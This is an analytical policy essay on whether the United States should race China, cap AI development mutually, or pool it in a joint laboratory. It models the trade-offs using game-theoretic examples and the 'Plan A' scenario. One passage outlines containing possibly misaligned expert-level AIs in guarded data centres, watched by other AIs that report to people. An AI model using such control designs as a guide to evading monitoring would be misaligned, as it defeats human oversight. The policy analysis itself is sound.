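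The argument also depends on the leader being the safer developer. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers neglect alignment. Shultz adds that American companies are plainly not "carefully preventing" misalignment, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. This objection is serious because, if both sides are about equally careless, it matters much less for safety which arrives first, and the case for keeping the lead then rests mostly on who should hold power.

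Parrack proposes that the United States use its advantage in computing power to improve safety without giving up many months of its lead. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China devotes half of its unit to research, the United States could match that research with one-eighteenth of its own computing power. It would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's remaining 0.5, and could put much of that into safety and security. Caution therefore looks feasible even with a short lead. But the computing power belongs to competing companies, so someone would still have to make them use it this way.

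### How an excluded rival might respond

A leader that tries to widen its lead may cause its rival to speed up. Mateusz compares an American AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which was followed by a Soviet bomb and a nuclear stand-off. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. Mateusz found that China's government, as of early 2025, was mostly interested in specific uses of AI and had not said whether it would seek a decisive advantage. An American push could therefore start the race it was meant to win, a point that is also part of Katzke and Futerman's Manhattan Trap.

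Supporters of the lead argue that China cannot speed up much without chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the American advantage in computing power is still growing. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in written testimony that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic also attributes the American lead in computing power partly to the controls.

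The controls have serious gaps, however. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Chip controls also do little against distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese companies were using distillation to close the gap rapidly. The controls seem to slow China down, but we can't conclude that they would hold it back if its government made superintelligence a national priority.

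Even if controls worked perfectly, a rival left behind might strike first. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the more successfully the United States holds China back, the more reason Beijing has to act.

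## The case for mutual limits without joint development

The leading country could also try to end the race by agreement while keeping its own technology. A cap on AI development in both countries would reduce the pressure to cut corners and the weaker country's motive to strike first. The leader would get much of the safety expected from pooling without giving its rival a copy of its best model.

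Many of the people who build advanced AI want governments to be able to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Axios describes the statement as a call for an international framework. OpenAI supported it and said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for starting early, because governments that have laid no groundwork will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

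### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published the same month, sets out such an agreement in detail as a year-by-year scenario. The scenario is called Plan A because the group recommends it rather than predicts it. The group puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5–20%. In the scenario, American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

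In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China begin by declaring their data centres and halting all new training while they negotiate. They then take joint control of the AI chip supply. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that this is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory and trace existing ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check the equipment that monitors the other's work.

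Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models and sell their services. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses when the models reach about the level of the best human experts.

Plan A would pause at that level on the view that people could still contain such systems even if they were misaligned. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment, and the two countries would go further only once they were confident of the results. Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo,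 who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance of a total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%, and he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The scenario also discusses a complete halt, called Plan S, which resembles the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues study. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length, the scenario treats a halt as preferable if the agreement is likely to last and more capable AI would do little for safety research, but it predicts that the agreement would collapse within a decade or so. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years. A ban that ended before anyone had solved alignment would put both countries back in the race.

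### Where Plan A stops short of pooling

Plan A requires far more sharing than a simple cap would. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but not customers' conversations with the models. Either government could then object to a line of research and negotiate a ban on it. People in every country could use the finished models, but the trained weights would stay secret, and no American company would have to build anything with a Chinese one.

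| | Simple cap | Plan A | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the best models | Each country's companies | Each country's companies, in inspected data centres | One laboratory for both countries |
| Algorithms | Secret | Public | Shared between the two countries |
| Weights of the best models | Secret | Secret | A version for each country |

The authors want to keep the weights secret for two reasons. First, anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards, for example to get help designing a biological weapon. Second, a secret project could use the weights as a starting point. The authors expect that, without an agreement, AI would go from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. A secret project with few chips would need longer, but starting from the weights would let it skip most of the work.

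This reasoning also counts against pooling, because either government could take its version of the joint laboratory's model to a hidden data centre and train it further. The laboratory could outpace such a project only if it kept advancing quickly, but Plan A is meant to stop before superintelligence.

Under Plan A, the United States would still give up most of the lead it gets from better research, because the algorithms would be published. It would keep control of its companies and its models' weights. Unless the deal also redistributed chips, it would keep its much larger stock of computing power, so it could run many more copies of an equally capable model under the same ceiling.

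### Whether the limits would hold

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Gordon Goldstein (2026) doubts that anyone can meet these conditions. (He is not the Goldstein who proposed the joint laboratory.) His article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites Anthropic's own warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic also pointed out that the inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and that whoever secretly carried on during a pause could take the lead.

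Plan A proposes counting chips instead of looking for training runs. Most AI chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are enormous and use as much electricity as a whole power plant can produce. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, and hides 1.5% of its share, its secret project would have roughly 0.15% of the world's total. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

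That estimate gets weaker over time because chips and algorithms improve, so the same hidden machines can do more each year. Alexander concedes that no such deal could work once someone could train a dangerous system on a university's computers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that publishing algorithms would make this possible sooner. The commenter would prefer to keep advanced research secret, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that they were open to stricter rules, but that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The commenter's version would also bring the two countries' research much closer to a joint project.

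The equipment for monitoring data centres is not ready either, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that devices to let existing data centres run models but not train new ones still need more work. If superintelligence is otherwise due in 2030, a president who took up the idea in 2029 would depend on equipment that somebody had started building years before. This is a good argument for what the laboratory staff asked for, whatever one thinks of the rest of Plan A.

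Pooling requires less inspection than a cap does. Under a cap, a secret project gets ahead as soon as it passes the ceiling, whereas under pooling it would have to overtake a joint laboratory working at full speed. Plan A narrows this difference by raising its ceiling quickly at first, but during the long pause a secret project would only have to pass a fixed ceiling.

The two governments would also need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, which American regulators think is dangerous. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement without a better procedure, particularly since each could cripple the other's economy. Kokotajlo replied that a better design would be welcome, and that even a loose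 arrangement with open research would improve on the present.

Under the scenario's "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each country's forces could quickly reach the other's new centres, so if the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

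Plan A calls for the data centres to be destroyed if the agreement collapses, because the plan would otherwise make a renewed race much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the two countries would hold back software while building ever more computing power, so if the pause failed, AI might improve itself about ten times faster than it would have without the agreement. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% in a race today, 5% if the agreement holds and 40% if it collapses. The agreement is then safer than racing only if the chance of collapse is below about 43%. If the data centres were destroyed, the risk after a collapse would fall from 40% towards 20%, and even a fragile agreement would be worth signing. But a government would have to believe that its rival would destroy machines worth trillions of dollars on time.

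### The cost of waiting

Limits on AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. Alexander replies that Plan A would delay very little of this, because the pause would come after people had AI at the level of top human experts, which could cure diseases and double or triple the size of the economy within a few years. If he is right, this also answers much of Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament.

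The economist Maxwell Tabarrok thinks the delay would achieve little. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making a 2026 model safe. He argues that safety has improved along with capability because customers want AI that does what they ask. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that under the plan developers would scale quickly to expert-level AI and pause only then, when researchers would have the relevant systems to study. Larsen's reply answers the point about 2023, but it doesn't show that companies would fail to solve alignment without a pause. Much of the disagreement about Plan A is over whether they would.

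The delay would be hardest to justify if superintelligence were not close. Mowshowitz thinks it probably is close, but accepts that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if nobody was going to build superintelligence before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests agreeing now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides much more open to a slowdown. People who doubt the danger could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since developers have already rushed past several points that people once considered obvious warning signs.

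### The rival in second place

Limits can also fail because the rival refuses them. Salib expects China to reject a cap that stops both countries where they are, because it would leave the United States ahead. He and Goldstein, who also wrote together about the joint laboratory, published *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October 2026.

Chinese commentators have expressed similar suspicions of American motives. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing down want to contain China and keep their technological dominance. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another means of containment.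 When an American columnist mentioned the history of US–Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, 2026). Such remarks may partly be bargaining.

A shared danger may not be enough to persuade a trailing state to accept a cap that keeps it behind. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning a race if there is no catastrophe, and values winning at 100, losing at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. If the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of racing is 0.8 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 22.4. A cap would reduce the risk to 5% but keep China in second place, which it values at 20, so the expected value of the cap is 0.95 × 20 = 19. China would therefore refuse the cap, even though it believes a catastrophe is four times as likely in a race.

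The United States could respond by making the race less attractive to China. Salib wants it to threaten to throttle China and to offer a mutual deal in return, or, in the words of the article's title, to "trade throttling for pacing". Throttling would presumably mean tighter restrictions on chips and other American technology. If throttling cut China's chance of winning from 20% to 5%, racing would be worth only 11.6 to China, and China would accept the cap, which is worth 19.

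Such a threat works only if the United States can throttle China's progress and would stop once China signed. Smuggling and distillation make it doubtful that the United States can. Stopping would require a change from Amodei's approach, which offers China no relief from export controls. If China expected the throttling to be permanent, the threat could also provoke it to strike early.

The other possible response is to offer China more than second place. If the deal gave China a tie it valued at 50, it could expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and would accept without a threat. Alexander makes this case for Plan A, arguing that China is losing the race and would gain from "an enforced tie". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing, given its lead in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign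 if it were catching up, but adds that the United States would then have more.

This is why the objection leads some people back towards pooling. Under a limit that preserves the gap, the rival has to share the restraint without sharing the gains, whereas a joint laboratory would share both. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models, Goldstein and Salib (2025) recommended collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They proposed a joint laboratory a month later.

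A leader has options between freezing its rival in second place and giving it half of everything. It could publish its algorithms, as in Plan A, or sell the rival more chips, and stop making concessions as soon as the rival was willing to sign. Pooling becomes necessary only if China insists on getting the model itself and an equal share of the computing power. Mowshowitz doubts that even a wise and cooperative American government could grant China formal equality without getting a lot in return. If he is right, an equal joint laboratory would be at least as hard for the United States to accept.

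## How the risk of misalignment changes the value of each choice

By joining an equal joint laboratory, the United States would give up its lead and possibly much of its computing power, but it might make a catastrophe less likely. A short calculation can compare the loss with the gain. Its numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of the real risks or stakes.

### Going alone or pooling

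Let the leader's own safe win be worth 1, and measure everything else against it.

| Outcome | Value to the leader | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins safely | 1 | 1 |
| The rival wins safely | l | 0.2 |
| Both states share a safe result | s | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe | −c | −1 |

If the leader goes alone, it wins the race with probability w, which is 0.8 in the example. A race that ends safely is then worth, on average,

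g = w + (1 − w)l = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

With p_R for the race risk and p_J for the joint risk, the two choices have these expected values:

Going alone: (1 − p_R)g − p_R × c

Pooling: (1 − p_J)s − p_J × c

Adding c to both turns them into (1 − p_R)(g + c) and (1 − p_J)(s + c). The leader does better by pooling when

(1 − p_J) / (1 − p_R) > (g + c) / (s + c).

The left side is the probability of a safe outcome with a joint project divided by the probability with a race. The right side is the value of a safe race divided by the value of a safe joint project, both measured relative to catastrophe. In the example, the right side is 1.84 / 1.6 = 1.15, so pooling is the better choice only if it makes a safe outcome more than 1.15 times as likely as a race does.

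| Race risk | Joint risk | Cost of catastrophe (c) | Going alone | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.656 | 0.520 |
| 30% | 15% | 1 | 0.288 | 0.360 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | −0.244 | 0.070 |

If the risk of misalignment is 10% when the leader goes alone and 5% under pooling, pooling makes a safe outcome only 5.6% more likely (0.95 / 0.90), and the leader should go alone. If the risks are 30% and 15%, pooling makes a safe outcome 21% more likely, and the leader should pool. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10 instead of 1, the ratio needed to justify pooling falls to about 1.02, so the leader should pool even when the risks are 10% and 5%.

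### The level of risk and the reduction in risk

Pooling halves the risk in every row of that table, but halving a small risk gains little. If pooling always halved the risk and a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1, the leader would switch from going alone to pooling at a race risk of about 23%. The leader would give up its prize for a perfectly safe joint project only if the race risk exceeded 13%. At a race risk of 10%, such a project would make a safe outcome only 11% more likely, which is not enough to justify giving up the prize.

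A high risk of misalignment is no reason to pool if pooling doesn't reduce it. When the joint risk equals the race risk, the left side of the rule is exactly 1, whether both risks are 5% or 60%. The right side is above 1 whenever the leader expects more from a safe race than from a safe joint project. Such a leader would race even if it saw a 60% chance of catastrophe either way, because its choice would affect only the 40% of cases without a catastrophe, where it expects more from racing.

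Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result for two states deciding whether to deploy AGI first or follow. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is aligned, but both states suffer the same loss if it is misaligned. Because a state bears that loss whether it goes first or follows, the loss cancels out when the state compares the two options, and a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment. One consequence is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state expects to lose by deploying but does so anyway because it expects to lose more by following.

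States in Tan's model can lead or follow, but they can't pool. The leader in the illustration can pool, but like Tan's states, it may still race towards an outcome that it expects to be bad. If a catastrophe is worth −10 and the risk is 10% whether the states race or pool, going alone is worth −0.244 to the leader and pooling is worth −0.46, so the leader goes alone.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a model in which danger can restrain competitors. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely the further ahead that firm gets. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both firms to race. At intermediate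 levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the danger is high enough, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

The two models reach different conclusions about whether a bigger danger slows a race because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is in front can lower the risk by slowing down, and there is no risk if neither firm gets ahead of the safety research. In Tan's basic model, a state that stands aside leaves the risk unchanged, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. So a leader needs to know both how large the danger is and how much of it comes from the race. If nearly all of it comes from the difficulty of alignment, and a joint project would face the same difficulty, even a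 high estimate of the danger gives the leader little reason to share.

### The cost of a catastrophe

The worse a catastrophe would be, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify pooling. The leader still gives up the difference between 0.84 and 0.6, but that difference matters less relative to what the leader could lose in a catastrophe.

| Cost of catastrophe (c) | Highest joint risk worth accepting if the race risk is 10% | If the race risk is 30% |
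|---|---|---|
| 1 | None is low enough | 19.5% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 29.8% |

If the harm from misalignment is set at 100, the leader should pool if that would lower a 10% risk to anything below 9.8%. It could hardly measure so small an improvement, so its decision would depend on whether it thought pooling was safer at all.

A cost of 1 is probably too low for human extinction. At that cost, the drop in value from a rival's victory to a catastrophe is only one and a half times the drop from the leader's own victory to its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. They leave this out of their payoff tables, and note that including it would strengthen the case against racing. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether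 the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity. For a leader with that extreme view, c is so large that the right side of the rule is practically 1.

A government may well use a lower number, because some losses of control would be survivable and a self-interested leading state counts only the harm to itself. Tan calculates that a planner acting for both states would count the catastrophe once for each state and would wait longer than either would alone.

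### When alignment is too hard for any project

Suppose alignment is so difficult that a race has a 99% chance of ending in catastrophe and a joint project a 97% chance. A safe outcome is three times as likely with the joint project, so the rule strongly favours pooling. But with c = 1, pooling is worth −0.95 and going alone −0.98, so the leader is only slightly better off giving up half of its prize to reduce the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points.

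At such odds, the leader should want neither state to build superintelligence. The value of that outcome, n, includes the benefits of weaker AI and the chance to build superintelligence later, when people understand alignment better. Not building is better than pooling when n + c exceeds (1 − p_J)(s + c). If n is 0.3, a little better for the leader than a safe win by its rival, not building is better once the joint risk is above about 19%.

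Pooling is then the best of the three choices only when the race risk is in a middle range. If pooling halves the risk and a catastrophe is worth −1, the leader does best by going alone when the race risk is below 23% and by pooling when it is between 23% and 37.5%. Above that, the leader is better off if nobody builds. If a catastrophe is worth −10, pooling is best only for race risks between about 4.3% and 5.7%. The earlier example, with a catastrophe worth −10 and risks of 10% from racing and 5% from pooling, is above this range. Pooling is worth 0.07 there, which is more than racing but much less than the 0.3 the leader gets if nobody builds.

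The people most alarmed by misalignment have the strongest reason to prefer pooling AI development over racing, but they have an even stronger reason to prefer halting it. This complicates the argument that shared danger is a reason to pool.

The leader cannot get n by stopping alone, since its rival might carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one way to stop together. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the agreement's executive council. Each would gather its own information on whether others were complying. Such an agreement could fail, but in the example with risks of 10% and 5% and a cost of 10, a halt would still be better than pooling unless its chance of collapsing into a race as dangerous as today's were above about 42%.

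A mutual pause also leaves the leader with more of its prize than pooling does. In Roussel and colleagues' game about a moratorium, two states that both pause keep the same odds of eventually winning, and the winner's system is safe. A state that races instead improves its odds but has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a winner-takes-all contest, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, it should prefer a mutual pause to racing against a paused rival if a catastrophe is worse than losing by at least about 4% of the value of a safe win. If the rival races regardless, the loss from a catastrophe has to be almost three times the value of a safe win before the leader should pause.

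The assumption that a pause removes all the danger is generous, but the game shows why a leader might accept limits on their own that it would never accept combined with an equal split. Under a pause, the leader gives up only a chance to improve its odds, whereas pooling, in the illustration, lowers the value of a safe outcome from 0.84 to 0.6.

### A leader that trusts its own care

So far, the race risk has been the same whoever wins. Many supporters of the American lead think that a Chinese victory would be more dangerous as well as less welcome. To represent this, let the risk be a if the leader wins the race and b if the rival wins. Going alone is then worth

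w[(1 − a) − a × c] + (1 − w)[(1 − b)l − b × c].

Tan finds that a state is more eager to deploy first if it believes its own project is safer than its rival's. Besides winning the ordinary prize, it expects to prevent the extra risk its rival would have brought. Tan calls this added value the "saviour premium", and in the symbols used here it equals c × (b − a). If the leader's own project has a 10% risk, its rival's has a 30% risk and a catastrophe costs 10, the premium is 2, or twice the value of a safe win. The premium grows with the cost of a catastrophe, so the state that fears misalignment most may also be the most eager to deploy first.

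However, the premium is a reason to keep a careless rival from building superintelligence by itself, and pooling might also achieve that. Suppose the joint project has a 10% risk of misalignment, the same as the leader's own project. If misalignment is worth −10 to the leader, going alone is worth −0.65 and pooling −0.46. The leader should then pool, because going alone leaves a 20% chance that it loses the race and is exposed to the rival's 30% risk. If misalignment is worth only −1, going alone is worth 0.61 and pooling 0.44, so the leader should keep its lead.

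Distrust of the rival's safety work can therefore favour either choice. It raises the leader's estimate of the race risk, but it may also raise the estimate of the joint risk, if the rival's engineers and officials would bring their habits to the merged laboratory. In the example with a cost of 10, the leader should pool only if the joint risk is below about 12%.

The leader may also underestimate its own risk of misalignment. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified pressing ahead because they believed they would be more careful than their competitors, and they cannot all be right. States have the same problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has sought AI dominance while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. If they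 are right, an American government that assumes that its own risk is low and China's is high will overvalue going alone.

### What a shared result is worth

The value of a safe joint outcome, s, may be the hardest number to settle, and the leader's decision is sensitive to it. The 0.6 in the example is halfway between the values of losing safely and winning safely. With a catastrophe cost of 1 and risks of 10% and 5%, the leader would switch to pooling if s were above 0.74. With risks of 30% and 15%, it would switch back to going alone if s were below 0.52.

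The most obvious influence on s is the size of the leader's share. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a guarantee of controlling 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of controlling everything. If they are right, a half share is worth more than the midpoint between losing and winning, and s should be above 0.6. But a leader with an 80% chance of winning would get only a 50% share in an equal laboratory, which is a much worse trade than giving up a 20% chance for a 20% share. In a race with even odds, g would fall to 0.6, the same as s, and any reduction in risk would justify pooling.

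Uncertainty about who will win makes pooling more attractive, but how much depends on the odds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) grants that a state that expects to win may prefer a race. It argues that even current leaders face expected losses from an uncoordinated race, because nobody can be certain of winning. But the leader in the illustration has a one-in-five chance of defeat and still does better by racing when the risks are 10% and 5% and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1.

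An unequal split would raise s for the leader. Tan calculates how much of the prize the follower would need before competition stopped pushing states to deploy before the combined benefits outweighed the combined risks. With a 10% risk, a catastrophe cost of 1 and an investment of 0.1, the follower needs a third of the prize. With a catastrophe cost of 10, it needs about 48%, and the required share never reaches half. If the leader kept two-thirds and valued its share in proportion to its size, s would be about 0.73, though the follower might refuse those terms.

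Shares of power are harder to value than shares of wealth, because power depends on what the other side has. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's. Suppose the winner of a race has a capability of 1 and the loser 0, while pooling gives both states 1 because they can copy the model. With a coefficient of 1, a rival's gain hurts the leader as much as an equal gain of its own helps, so the value of pooling, s, is exactly halfway between losing and winning, or 0.6 on the scale used here. A coefficient of one half raises s to 0.73. A coefficient of 3 lowers it to 0.4, at which even risks of 30% and 15% would not justify pooling at a catastrophe cost of 1.

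That formula has no term for a catastrophe. The paper argues that the danger of domination is immediate while misalignment lies in the future, and it concludes that competition pushes safety below the level that would be best for everyone. A government that thinks this way ignores c, so no estimate of the race risk will change its choice.

How much the leader dislikes its rival's values affects both l and s. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. We can represent such officials by setting the value of a rival's safe win at −1, the same as a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption in their example of a government that builds because it fears China will.

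Whether this hatred of losing rules out pooling depends on how it changes s, the value of a shared result. The leader still has a 20% chance of losing the race, so g drops from 0.84 to 0.6. If a shared result were still worth 0.6, the right side of the rule would be 1, and the leader should pool for any reduction in risk, since pooling would insure it against defeat. If it valued a shared result halfway between winning and losing, s would be 0 and the right side would be 1.6. Even a perfectly safe joint project would then be worth joining only if the race risk exceeded 37.5%.

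A leader that fears defeat has good reason to pool development if it believes the joint project would protect it from its rival. Goldstein and Salib's plan, which gives each state its own version of the model, would help with the clash of values. It would do less for a leader whose real objection is to its rival having equal power.

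## Whether racing makes developers cut corners on safety

The calculations so far used assumed values for the race risk and the joint risk. The joint risk is lower only if competition makes developers less careful and pooling would end that kind of competition. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how racing affects developers' caution, and since early 2026 some direct evidence has also come from the companies.

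### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

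A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams, or how much more a team values its own safe win than a rival's. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

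*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, each team's safety level is half its capability, so strong teams take some care and weak ones take almost none. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, its safety level averages one-third, and the risk of disaster is 67%.

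If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, because the second team is less willing to risk disaster to overtake the leader. This supports the argument that a long lead lets a country be careful, but it also means that a leader can make room for more safety by making its victory less frightening to its rival.

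The formulas give these risks of disaster at maximum enmity:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Nobody knows the right value of µ for AI, so the model's figures are not forecasts. When µ is higher, skill matters more and skipping precautions is less likely to change who wins, so teams skip fewer of them. In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The enmity between teams determines whether it is safer for them to know everyone's capability or only their own. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if they know only their own and 42% if they know everyone's.

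### Merging the teams

If all the teams merge into one, no rival is left to overtake it, so it chooses total safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

A partial merger achieves much less. If two of five teams merge, leaving four, the risk falls from 80% to 75% when nobody knows any capabilities (with µ = 1 and maximum enmity), and from 83% to 80% otherwise. Having fewer teams can even be slightly more dangerous when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

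The model supports pooling less strongly than the fall to zero suggests. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, so all the danger comes from competition. If alignment is too hard even for a patient developer, a merged project could still fail. The model also leaves out the extra researchers and computing power a merged team would have, and these would make a partial merger more useful than the figures suggest.

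Another simplification is that a team can lose no more from a disaster than the value of a safe win. Later models, including Tan's, drop this limit. In this model, a worse disaster can be represented only as lower enmity, because losing to a rival then seems mild by comparison. In the previous calculations, a rival's safe win is worth 0.2 and a disaster is worth −1, so enmity is 0.8/2, or 0.4. If µ = 1, two teams that know each other's capability then face a 35% risk of disaster. If a disaster is worth −10 instead, enmity is about 0.07 and the risk is 7%.

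### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

A leader could give up less by sharing only safety techniques with its rival and keeping its AI models to itself, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how this attempt to reduce the danger could backfire. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too.

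In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity between two states is fairly low and one is a step ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states wait, and if the other state catches up, both use the safer version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that lowered the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states that had been waiting would start deploying their most powerful version. These results are the best case, since Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

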